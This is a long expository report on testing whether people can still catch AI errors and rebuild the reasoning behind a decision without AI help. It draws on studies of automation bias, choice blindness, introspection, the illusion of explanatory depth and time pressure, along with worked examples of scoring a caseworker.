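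Small tests make these measures unreliable for one person. Someone who catches 8 of 10 planted errors could have a true hit rate from about 49% to 94%. If they catch all ten, the z-score of their hit rate is infinite and the formula gives no usable score. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count of objections and 1 to each total number of cases, which turns 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11. Ten faulty cases per person may be enough to compare two large groups, but not to decide whether a particular surgeon is fit to work without the AI.

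### How many cases should be faulty?

In most experiments on wrong AI advice, between a third and a half of the advice is wrong, but real faults can be much rarer. Dr Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), supposes that about 0.4% of people in a North American screening population have the disease. Wolfe notes that readers miss a larger share of cases as the disease becomes rarer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* likewise warns that giving radiologists a list with an unusually high share of cancers may shift their threshold without their realising it.

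The shift is reasonable. Suppose the caseworkers kept their original scores of 80% hits and 10% false alarms. In 1,000 files, 20 of them faulty, they would object correctly to 16 and wrongly to 98. About six in seven objections would be mistaken, and most people would start objecting less.

Signal detection theory can show how much less. For someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and who counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, the best criterion is

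c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the share of faulty cases. With a d′ of 2.12 and 30% of cases faulty, the best c is 0.40, which gives about 75% hits. With 2% faulty, it is 1.83, which gives only 22%. The person is just as good at telling the cases apart in both tests. A doctor who thinks that missing an allergy is much worse than checking a file for nothing should object more often than this formula recommends, but her hit rate would probably still fall as faults became rarer.

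A test with many faulty files will tend to overstate how many mistakes people catch at work. A realistic share of faulty files is often impractical, because at a rate of 2%, each person would have to read 1,000 files to encounter 20 faulty ones. Testers usually compromise by including more faulty files and reporting d′ as well as hits, since d′ should depend less on the share. Comparisons between groups or dates also require the same share of faulty files in each test.

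People's beliefs about the share also matter, so testers should give everyone the same information about it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people knew that an AI was usually but not always right. In one, people checked the AI's answers by doing their own research online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Letting people use the web during a test therefore doesn't guarantee that they will use it to look for mistakes.

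### What experiments with wrong AI answers have found

Some experiments, including the mammography experiment with 27 radiologists described earlier, have measured people only when they could see the AI's advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues first gave the radiologists ten mammograms with correct suggestions, which may have taught them to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Moderately experienced readers did nearly as badly as beginners. They were correct 24.8% of the time when the suggestion was wrong and 81.3% of the time when it was right.

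Beginners changed a wrong suggestion to the correct rating about as often (19.8% of the time) as they changed a correct suggestion to a wrong rating (20.3%). This comparison slightly understates their ability to spot wrong suggestions, because it gives no credit to a reader who rejected a wrong suggestion but then chose another wrong rating. Because the radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, the experiment can't show how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly on their own.

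An experiment with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, has the same limitation. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten questions each, along with an AI's answers, of which six were right and four were wrong. People who saw only the AI's answers chose the correct answer 27.5% of the time when the AI was wrong, and chose a wrong answer 37.5% of the time when it was right. They scored 48.5% overall, less than the 60% they would have scored by copying the AI.

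People who also saw an explanation written by the AI did better on both measures. They recovered from 47.5% of the wrong answers and abandoned only 10.8% of the right ones. A tester who recorded only agreement with the AI would have missed half of this improvement. But there was no unaided group, so we can't tell whether these people would have recovered from more or fewer of the wrong answers on their own.

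Other experiments include that comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without an AI. The AI sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with its false marks. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. An experiment in which the AI's only planted errors were missed aneurysms would not have found the false alarms that the AI caused.

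*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports a nursing study that used a graded score instead of counting objections. In the study, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI's prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with AI notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both. The score was how well their ratings separated emergencies from other patients.

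Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A 100% drop would mean that participants' ratings no longer distinguished emergencies from stable patients, and a larger drop means that participants were more worried about the stable patients. Participants without AI had easily handled some of the same cases, so an unaided test alone would have missed this problem.

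In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) compare people working with and without a chatbot on short reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation each time. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right on puzzles where it was set to be accurate and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong, although they consulted it only about half the time. They were also more confident than the people who worked alone.

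When people consulted the chatbot, they overrode 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. Treating these as hits and false alarms gives a d′ of about 0.62, which is poor. This figure is rough because it pools different people and leaves out puzzles where they chose not to consult the chatbot. Overriding a wrong answer doesn't guarantee a correct one. Across the paper's three experiments, people who consulted a wrong chatbot followed it 73.2% of the time, corrected it 19.7% of the time, and replaced its answer with another wrong one 7.1% of the time.

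In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. This group overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, but only 7.8% of its right answers, compared with 12.4%. By the same rough method, d′ was 0.31 in the control group and 1.22 with payment and feedback, while c fell only from 1.00 to 0.81. So the improvement came mostly from telling right answers from wrong ones, not from objecting more often, which is the opposite of the caseworkers' example. The experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, and few jobs provide feedback so quickly.

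Even the experiments with an unaided comparison don't quite measure what a person needs when she is responsible for an AI's draft. Without the AI, people read the scan or solved the puzzle from scratch rather than looking for mistakes in a finished text. An unaided test can include an AI's earlier draft in the file, as long as the person can't ask an AI to check it. But the draft may mislead her, so a low score could reflect its influence as well as her own ability. Giving a comparable group the same file without the draft would help separate the two.

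### Are planted errors realistic?

Researchers who build tests for AI reviewers have found that planted errors can be too easy, too hard, or easy for the wrong reason. The scores from these tests don't measure people's ability, but the researchers' experience is useful to anyone writing test material. Litvak's first errors were so basic that the AI models found them too easily, and making harder ones required deleting text as well as changing it.

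Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, had an AI insert 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 computer science papers, one per copy. People who examined 50 of these contradictions judged that 34% didn't fit with the surrounding sentences and that 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. A person could catch contradictions like these by noticing that a sentence seemed out of place, without understanding what it contradicted. Asking people to explain each objection would reveal some of these cases.

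The same researchers tested their AI reviewer on real mistakes that had led scientists to withdraw papers. It found only 16% of these mistakes, or 26% under looser marking, compared with more than 70% of the contradictions planted in papers' main claims. Planted errors may be easier to find, but the difference in subject could also explain much of the gap, because the withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and theoretical physics and the reviewer was designed for machine learning.

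Teo and colleagues also sorted contradictions by how closely they related to a paper's main claims, and AI reviewers generally found fewer of the less closely related ones. A test for people should also grade its errors by importance. Otherwise, a doctor who catches three wrong dates but misses a penicillin allergy would score higher than one who catches only the allergy.

Sound cases need as much care as faulty ones. Litvak didn't assess the flaws his papers already had before he added more. If a supposedly sound file contains a real mistake, the tester will record a false alarm against the person who finds it. Experts should check the files beforehand, and whoever marks the test should look into any unexpected objection.

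Testers can avoid clumsy joins by using mistakes that an AI really made. In a related experiment, Cohen and colleagues used six visual puzzles that an AI had solved and four that it had got wrong, without altering its answers. But testers can't decide what mistakes the AI will make. It may make twenty errors of one kind and none of the kind that matters most in the job.

Even well-made errors vary greatly in difficulty. In the coding experiment, people fixed 75% of the silent defects in one task and 8% in another, a difference that hadn't shown up in the pilot. If staff took the easier task before they began using an AI and the harder one a year later, they would seem to have lost most of their skill. Giving half of them the tasks in the opposite order would prevent this.

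## How can a test tell reconstructed reasoning from an invented explanation?

Catching a planted error shows that someone can object to a bad decision, but if she has to answer for the decision, she must also be able to explain it. Explanations are harder to mark than objections, because people can give fluent and sincere reasons for choices they never made.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People immediately noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%). Including swaps that people said afterwards they had noticed, the total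 was no more than 26%. Many people explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, and some mentioned features that only that face had. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

Three raters scored how emotional, detailed and certain each explanation was, without knowing which ones followed a swap. They gave explanations of swapped choices about the same scores as explanations of choices that hadn't been swapped. A marker who rewards detail and confidence would therefore reward invented reasons too, and a second marker's agreement wouldn't show that the reasons were real.

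Participants in this experiment had nothing at stake and didn't need a reason to find a face attractive, so an official who applies written rules to a file might notice a swapped decision more often. But the effect extends beyond faces. *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which applies the method to investments and pensions, notes that many people miss such swaps even when researchers account for participants' attention and engagement.

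### Do people know why they decided?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments, and that when asked for reasons, they look for a plausible cause and report that. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

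People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from the novel *Rabbit, Run*, some with and some without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same, so the readers' reports were no more accurate than outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than what observers would say from a general description of the situation.

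They accepted that reports are often right, especially when the real cause is obvious and plausible. They expected professionals to do fairly well, because professionals have learned rules about what should count. This makes the tester's job harder, because a caseworker who correctly lists the criteria for a benefit may be describing the rules she was taught, which she could have done before opening the file.

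Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that people can report accurately on information they were paying attention to if they are asked soon afterwards about a specific episode. In many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, researchers had asked too late, or had asked questions people could answer without consulting their memories. In others, they had asked about something that had never been in anyone's memory, such as why a person had behaved differently from people in another group. When researchers asked about each decision as it happened, the reports closely matched the behaviour. In one card-sorting experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

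More recent evidence also favours the reply, at least for simple choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between homes that differed in nine ways, such as size and kitchen quality, and then to say how much weight they had given each feature. The reported weights correlated well with those the researchers inferred from the choices, averaging 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies. For films, the average was 0.57. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and earned money for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately than that person did, which by Nisbett and Wilson's own standard shows some self-knowledge.

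But individuals ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about how introspective they were didn't predict who would do well. The researchers had also told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose, an instruction few employers give.

People who work through the evidence themselves can often explain how they did it if asked promptly. Someone who accepted an AI's recommendation without looking at the evidence has no such process to remember. The reasons they give have to come from the AI's explanation, the rules or a guess, but may sound just as good.

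### Recalling, justifying and rebuilding

Suppose a council pays an emergency rent grant to people who meet two conditions. They must have lived in the city for a year, unless they are fleeing violence or have just left foster care. They must also have less than £3,000 in savings, not counting injury compensation or money set aside for a funeral. An AI recommends refusing a grant to Ms Reid and gives six reasons: she has lived in the city for seven months, she isn't fleeing violence, she hasn't just left care, she has £4,200 in savings, none of it is injury compensation, and none of it is for a funeral. A caseworker, Dora, signs the refusal.

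A tester could ask Dora to do three things. She could *recall the AI's explanation* by listing the six reasons, but this tests her memory, and she would score the same even if the explanation were wrong. She could *justify the decision*, for example by saying that Ms Reid's savings are over the limit. That is a good reason, but Dora could have found it by starting from the refusal and searching the rules for support. Or she could *rebuild the path from evidence to conclusion*, starting with the tenancy agreement and bank statements, finding that Ms Reid fails both conditions, and seeing that failing either one is enough for a refusal.

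Accountability requires the third. Ms Reid is entitled to a justification, but if she appeals with proof that she was fleeing violence, Dora also has to know whether this changes the result. It doesn't, because the savings are still too high. Accountability doesn't require Dora to remember the AI's explanation, since the council can keep a copy.

Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't show how Dora made the original decision, because she may have signed the refusal without reading the file and only worked out the reasons later. It does show that she can justify the refusal now, which is the purpose of the test. An investigator who wants to know what she did that day needs notes or computer logs from the time.

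Wenshuo Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a similar distinction about AI models that explain human decisions. A model can predict someone's choice and write a plausible rationale without identifying what produced the choice. Wang recommends asking whether a weaker system, such as one that invents reasons after seeing the outcome, could pass the same evaluation. The same check works for tests of people. Someone who has memorised the AI's explanation should fail, and so should someone who has seen only the decision and the rules.

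### Scoring a reconstruction

Before the test, experts who haven't seen the AI's explanation should work through the case and map the decisive steps. The map gives the evidence for each step and what would change it. It also shows how the steps fit together, which a list of reasons does not. Ms Reid's map has two branches, either of which leads to refusal. In medicine or law, competent experts may reach the same conclusion by different routes, and the map should include every route they consider sound.

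During the test, the person has the file and anything else the access rules allow. They should first give their account in their own words, because later questions may give away the answers. They should get credit for a step only if they say what evidence supports it. They could take "Her savings are too high" from the AI's summary, but to say "the March statement shows £4,200" they at least have to find the right page.

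Two people should then mark each account against the map independently, without knowing who wrote it or whether the writer normally works with AI. The tester should report how often they agreed, and allow for agreement by chance. Suppose they judge whether each of 100 steps is present, each says "present" for 70, and they agree on 86. Two markers who said "present" that often at random would agree on about 58% of steps (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The usual statistic, kappa, is the share of the remaining possible agreement that they achieved:

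κ = (0.86 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.67

A low kappa means that the scores depend heavily on who did the marking. Even when kappa is high, the markers may only be agreeing about how convincing an invented explanation is. To check for this, the tester can borrow Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. The tester asks a few people who have seen only the decision and the rules to write explanations, then mixes these in with the others. If the outsiders' explanations score as well as the rest, marking against the map rewards guesswork.

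Dora does well at this stage. She names five of the AI's six reasons, forgetting only the one about a funeral. The tester then asks her eight yes-or-no questions about what would change the decision:

| Would Ms Reid get the grant if … | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| she had lived in the city for two years? | No |
| she had £1,000 in savings? | No |
| she were fleeing violence? | No |
| she were fleeing violence and had just left foster care? | No |
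| she had lived in the city for two years and had £1,000 in savings? | Yes |
| she were fleeing violence and had £1,000 in savings? | Yes |
| she had just left foster care and all her savings were injury compensation? | Yes |
| she had lived in the city for two years and £2,000 of her savings were for a funeral? | Yes |

Dora answers "yes" to all eight, because each question changes something on the AI's list. She gets four right, the average score from tossing a coin. She remembered the AI's account but couldn't use it, and she would wrongly tell Ms Reid that proof of violence would win the appeal. Averaging her 83% for reasons with her 50% for the questions would give 67% and hide this problem, so the tester should report the two scores separately.

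Eight questions are too few for the score alone to settle the matter. Someone who guesses has a 64% chance of getting at least four right, though only a 3.5% chance of getting seven or eight. Someone who normally gets three quarters of such questions right still has an 11% chance of getting four or fewer. The tester can learn more from Dora's pattern of answers than from her total, since the pattern suggests that she thinks the refusal depends on every reason in the list.

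Hypothetical questions are useful here because Dora can't answer them from memory, and her tester wants to know what she can work out now. Ericsson and Simon objected to asking people how they would have reacted in other circumstances, since they have no memory of what happened to draw on, but that objection doesn't apply to this test.

The tester next changes one fact and gives Dora a file on a man who has also lived in the city for seven months and has £4,200 in savings, but who is fleeing violence. The correct decision is still a refusal. If Dora approves the grant, she is probably making the same mistake as before. Someone who simply repeats the old decision would get this case right, so the tester needs another file with the same facts except that the savings are £1,000. This applicant should get the grant. Getting both cases right is better evidence of reasoning than getting only one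 right. The new files should also use different wording and put the facts in different places, so that people can't just look for the line that has changed.

Oral questioning can show whether a vague written answer came from poor reasoning or poor writing. An examiner can ask where the file supports a claim, or why one fact matters more than another. Because examiners can accidentally give hints, each person should get the same main questions, and a second marker should score a transcript.

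Examiners should accept "I don't know" as an answer. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who could tell from patterns whether he was about to win on a wheel of fortune, but said he didn't know how the patterns differed. The experimenters kept pressing him until he invented a description, which was wrong. He had a skill he couldn't put into words, and that is a good reason to test people on new cases as well as with questions. Where responsibility is critical, though, a person must be able to explain a correct decision as well as make it.

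### Why people can't mark themselves

All this takes hours of expert time. Asking Dora whether she understands the decision would be much quicker, but people tend to overrate how well they can explain things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the classic experiments by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil. People rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

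*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. Dora can use the grant system every day without being able to say how its conditions combine. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know something because they could easily look it up or ask an AI, but that feeling is of little use in a test without AI.

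In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) compared people's ratings of their own understanding with grades for their answers. They randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students, to one of four chatbots. The first was an ordinary chatbot that gave complete answers, the second asked people to explain its answers in their own words, the third raised counterarguments, and the fourth gave hints. Each person spent six to eight minutes learning a university-level concept and ten to fifteen minutes on a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher graded using a prepared marking scheme.

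People with the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 on average, but scored 1.90 out of 3 on the question. Those who had to explain the answers back rated themselves lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36, so the self-ratings ranked these two chatbots in the wrong order. On the puzzle, the ordinary chatbot's users scored 1.40 out of 4, the lowest of the four groups. The group with hints scored highest, more than a standard deviation above the ordinary chatbot's users (p = 0.002).

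The evidence is weaker for the concept task than for the puzzle. The overall difference in concept scores wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.156), and neither was the difference between the explain-back and ordinary groups after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.073). Whether the self-ratings reliably differed is also unclear, because the paper's statistics for them largely repeat those for the graded scores. A rating of 4.65 out of 5 and a grade of 1.90 out of 3 aren't in the same units, so the gap between them isn't an exact measure of overconfidence. Only one person graded the answers. No group worked without AI, so the experiment can't show that the ordinary chatbot left people worse off than studying alone. It also tested understanding only straight after each task, so it can't show whether that understanding lasted.

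Other studies have found similar results. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people tried to predict an AI's decisions after seeing explanations of how it worked. When the explanations were fully correct, 59% said they understood the AI. When only 55% of the explanations were correct, 37% still said so, although their predictions were substantially worse. Self-ratings correlated at best weakly to moderately with accuracy.

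An AI's explanation can also, by itself, raise people's ratings of their own understanding. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that 128 people rated their understanding and trust higher when charts about an AI's predictions came with explanations written by another AI. They may have understood more, but their ratings can't show this. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that people struggle to tell whether they have understood an explanation or merely read a fluent one.

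A tester can't correct people's self-ratings by subtracting a point from each, because the size and even the direction of the error vary. In Eleftheriou and colleagues' experiment, the people who had to explain things back were less sure of themselves than the ordinary chatbot's users but did better. Ericsson and Simon remark that researchers would ask people for the solution to a problem rather than just ask them to raise their hands when they had solved it.

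Self-ratings are still worth collecting before the test, as long as they don't count towards the score. If Dora predicts seven right answers out of eight and gets four, she needs to learn how the conditions combine, and her manager knows she won't ask for help when she needs it.

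## How does a time limit change the result?

A time limit changes what a test measures, from whether someone has an ability to whether she can use it before a decision is due. Dora might have answered all eight questions correctly given a whole afternoon with the rules, but that would be little use to Ms Reid if her landlord wants the rent by noon.

A time limit can also turn a test of reasoning into a test of reading speed. Suppose a file has 6,000 words and the limit is an hour. Someone who reads 250 words a minute finishes reading after 24 minutes and has 36 left to think. Someone who reads 150 words a minute, perhaps because English is her second language, needs 40 minutes and has 20 left. If she scores lower, the tester can't tell whether she reasons less well or just had less time to think.

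### Speed and accuracy

People usually make more mistakes when they hurry, which psychologists call the *speed-accuracy trade-off*. A score under one limit is a single point on a curve. Typically the curve stays flat while the person takes in the material, then climbs, then levels off. A simple formula for limits longer than the reading time is

score = ceiling × (1 − e^(−(t − r)/p))

where t is the limit, r is the time spent reading before any answers come, and p is the pace, with a larger p meaning a slower climb. Suppose Elena reads for 8 minutes, has a pace of 10 minutes and would eventually find 90% of the contradictions in a file. Farid reads for 2 minutes and has a pace of 5, but he would never find more than 60%. Their scores would be:

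| Limit | Elena | Farid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 16% | 48% |
| 20 minutes | 63% | 58% |
| 40 minutes | 86% | 60% |

If the job allows ten minutes, Farid is the better person to have on duty. A shorter file or an earlier start would help Elena, but more time would barely help Farid.

The skilling effect can depend on the limit in the same way. If a year of AI use leaves people slower but no less capable, then on a ten-minute test they will score well below colleagues who didn't use AI, but on a long test they will score about the same. A study with a single limit could then report a serious loss or none, depending on the limit.

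In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, and removed the photographs after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. People answered alone, then saw a facial recognition system's answer and could change their own. The reported averages imply that unaided accuracy rose from about 63% at 2 seconds to 68% at 10 seconds (guessing would give 50%). Accuracy with the system's help rose only from 77.6% to 79.8%, so the time limit made less difference once people had help. In an earlier version with easier photographs, the effects weren't statistically significant, possibly because people did so well unaided that they had little room to improve.

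The evidence for professionals is weaker. Martinelli, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *The PERFORM Study*, tested 24 trainee obstetricians and gynaecologists without AI. The trainees got 73.2% right on 40 untimed questions and 49.6% on 20 timed ones. The timed questions were different and apparently harder, so the researchers raised the timed score to 56.5%. Their adjustment factor, 1.139, matches the ratio between AI models' scores on the two sets (76.9% and 67.5%), but the difference in difficulty may not be the same for doctors as for AI models. A better design would have given each question to half the trainees with a time limit and to the other half without one.

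To measure the effect of a time limit, testers have to set the limit themselves. When people work at their own pace, a slow answer can mean careful thought or a hard case, so comparing quick answers with slow ones doesn't isolate the effect of time. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judging whether content was true were right 74.1% of the time when they took more than 34 seconds and 67.3% of the time when they were quicker. But in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which asked people to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, accuracy fell as people took longer, apparently because they spent longer on the images they couldn't decide about.

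### When early help stops helping

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied how long people had and when they could use an AI. They recruited 393 American adults online and asked each to act as a city council member. In the scenario, a company had contaminated the local water and was offering to address the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, including a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder. They had to write an essay explaining whether to accept the offer.

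In a pilot without a time limit, people took 20 minutes on average, so the researchers gave some participants 10 minutes and others 30. They also randomly assigned people to have a chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it, or none of it. The chatbot was based on GPT-4o and loaded with the documents. Each of the eight groups had between 39 and 52 people.

An essay earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgment about whether a source was trustworthy. It lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors. An AI graded the essays, and one researcher checked 100 of them, with an average kappa of 0.76 on whether each argument was present. After time ran out, participants summarised the documents from memory (recall), rated each document's relevance, trustworthiness and stance (evaluation), and judged whether eight statements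 were right (comprehension). The average scores, adjusted for people's attitudes to AI and confidence, were:

| Measure | Time | AI early | AI throughout | AI late | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, points | 10 min | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| | 30 min | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Recall, out of 7 | 10 min | 1.96 | 1.85 | 1.94 | 2.11 |
| | 30 min | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |
| Evaluation | 10 min | 33.4% | 34.1% | 37.5% | 36.9% |
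| | 30 min | 42.7% | 39.5% | 45.6% | 45.3% |
| Comprehension | 10 min | 51.1% | 50.3% | 52.7% | 50.0% |
| | 30 min | 54.6% | 59.4% | 55.4% | 57.9% |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when they had 10 minutes, but people who started alone wrote the best essays when they had 30. The interaction between when people had the chatbot and how much time they had was statistically significant (F(3, 381) = 6.39, p < 0.001), with a partial eta squared of about 0.05. This means the interaction accounts for about 5% of the variation in scores that the other factors leave unexplained.

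The reversal is less clear in comparisons between particular groups. With 10 minutes, early users beat late users by 1.94 points, or roughly 0.7 standard deviations (p < 0.01), but their 1.05-point lead over people with no AI was not significant. With 30 minutes, people with no AI scored 1.25 points higher than early users and 1.05 points higher than people who had the chatbot throughout, about 0.4 standard deviations each. Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

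The stronger result is that, with an extra 20 minutes, essays improved by 3.91 points for late users and 3.01 for people with no AI, but only by 1.22 for people who had the chatbot throughout and 0.71 for early users.

Based on their logs, Zhi and colleagues think the reason is that people who had the chatbot throughout became anchored to the first picture they formed with its help. With 30 minutes, these people saw an average of 6.73 valid arguments from the chatbot, but their essays contained only 4.42. The extra time added an average of only 0.07 arguments that the chatbot hadn't already made, compared with 1.80 for late users. People with the chatbot throughout also opened fewer documents while writing than people without it (2.42 compared with 3.63). Few had copied its text, and they most often used it to check or clarify something.

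People without AI wrote essays that were more one-sided when they had 30 minutes than when they had 10. People who used AI late made roughly as many arguments but balanced them better.

The recall scores are the closest of these to an unaided test, because people answered from memory about a case they had just decided. With 30 minutes, people who had used the chatbot throughout remembered the main ideas of about two documents, compared with three for people with no AI (p < 0.05, roughly 0.6 standard deviations). With 10 minutes, all groups remembered about two on average, so a tester who used only the short limit would have found no sign that the chatbot affected memory. Evaluation and comprehension scores differed little with chatbot access, except that people with 30 minutes and the chatbot throughout correctly judged the trustworthiness of 34.0% of the documents, compared with 44.3% for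 people without it.

Participants also rated their own critical thinking. These ratings didn't differ significantly between the access groups, but people with 30 minutes rated themselves somewhat higher than people with 10. The questions were about habits such as examining the logic of an argument, so they may have been too general to detect what happened in one task.

These results come from members of the public doing a civic exercise that required no expertise. None of them was accountable for the decision or took a later test on a new case, so the experiment doesn't measure how AI use affects a professional's unaided ability. The early users worked without the chatbot for the last 20 of their 30 minutes, but their essays were no better than those of people who kept it.

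### What assisted scores hide under pressure

Two earlier experiments show how much an AI can mask the effect of hurrying. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying rules shown on the screen. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. The AI's recommendations averaged 0.70.

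In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a countdown for the session and another that suggested taking 60 seconds per puzzle. If they overran the 60 seconds, the numbers merely turned red, but the countdowns still had a large effect:

| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 |
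| AI's advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 |

The AI raised scores by 0.11 points without the timer and by 0.23 with it. The groups without AI had about 20 people each, so these figures are imprecise. Unaided scores fell by nearly a quarter under the time limit, but a manager who saw only the assisted scores would think that hurrying had almost no effect on performance.

People kept their assisted scores up partly by relying on the AI. They followed 59% of its wrong or inferior recommendations with the timer and 41% without it (p = 0.008). The rise was smaller, from 36% to 44%, among people who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's.

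Other experiments don't agree on whether time pressure makes people accept more wrong advice. Hua and colleagues found no significant increase, though their system made only two errors at each time limit. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a time limit. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been on the right side of a clinical threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The time limit didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, which a test that marked answers only as right or wrong would have missed.

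Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated emergency cases based on injured children at a US hospital. A recorded voice reported each case in 73 to 108 seconds. The clinicians had until 30 seconds after the recording ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They worked either without AI, with a display that organised the findings, or with that display plus recommendations. The researchers had deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

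The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the display and recommendations as without AI (95% interval 1.21 to 2.70). The display alone made no significant difference (odds ratio 1.26, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.98). Without AI, clinicians made the correct yes-or-no decision only about 56% of the time, but the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases.

The recommendations may not have produced the whole gain. They appeared only when the voice finished, and in about a third of the decisions with a correct recommendation, the clinician had already answered and moved on. Among final answers given before the voice finished, 64% were right in the recommendation condition, compared with 55% in the condition with the same display but no recommendations. Clinicians gave about half of all first answers before hearing any physical examination findings. Every case had a time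 limit, so the experiment can't show how the same clinicians would have done with more time.

### Choosing the limit

The best starting point for a test's time limit is the deadline people face in the real task. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor operators by examination, and its *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (2021) requires examiners to set clear boundary conditions for when an operator must complete a critical task. Engineers can work out some of these deadlines from how the plant behaves. The American Nuclear Society's standard *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) covers how to calculate, validate and document them.

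The time listed on a test sheet is not always a deadline. *Respond to Quadrant Power Tilt in Excess of Technical Specifications*, an operator test written by Zommers, allows 20 minutes but marks the task as not time-critical. Testers elsewhere should also distinguish time allowances from deadlines. A caseworker who must give an answer during a phone call fails if the answer is late. But if she normally takes an hour and nothing happens when she takes 70 minutes, finishing late is evidence about workload more than competence.

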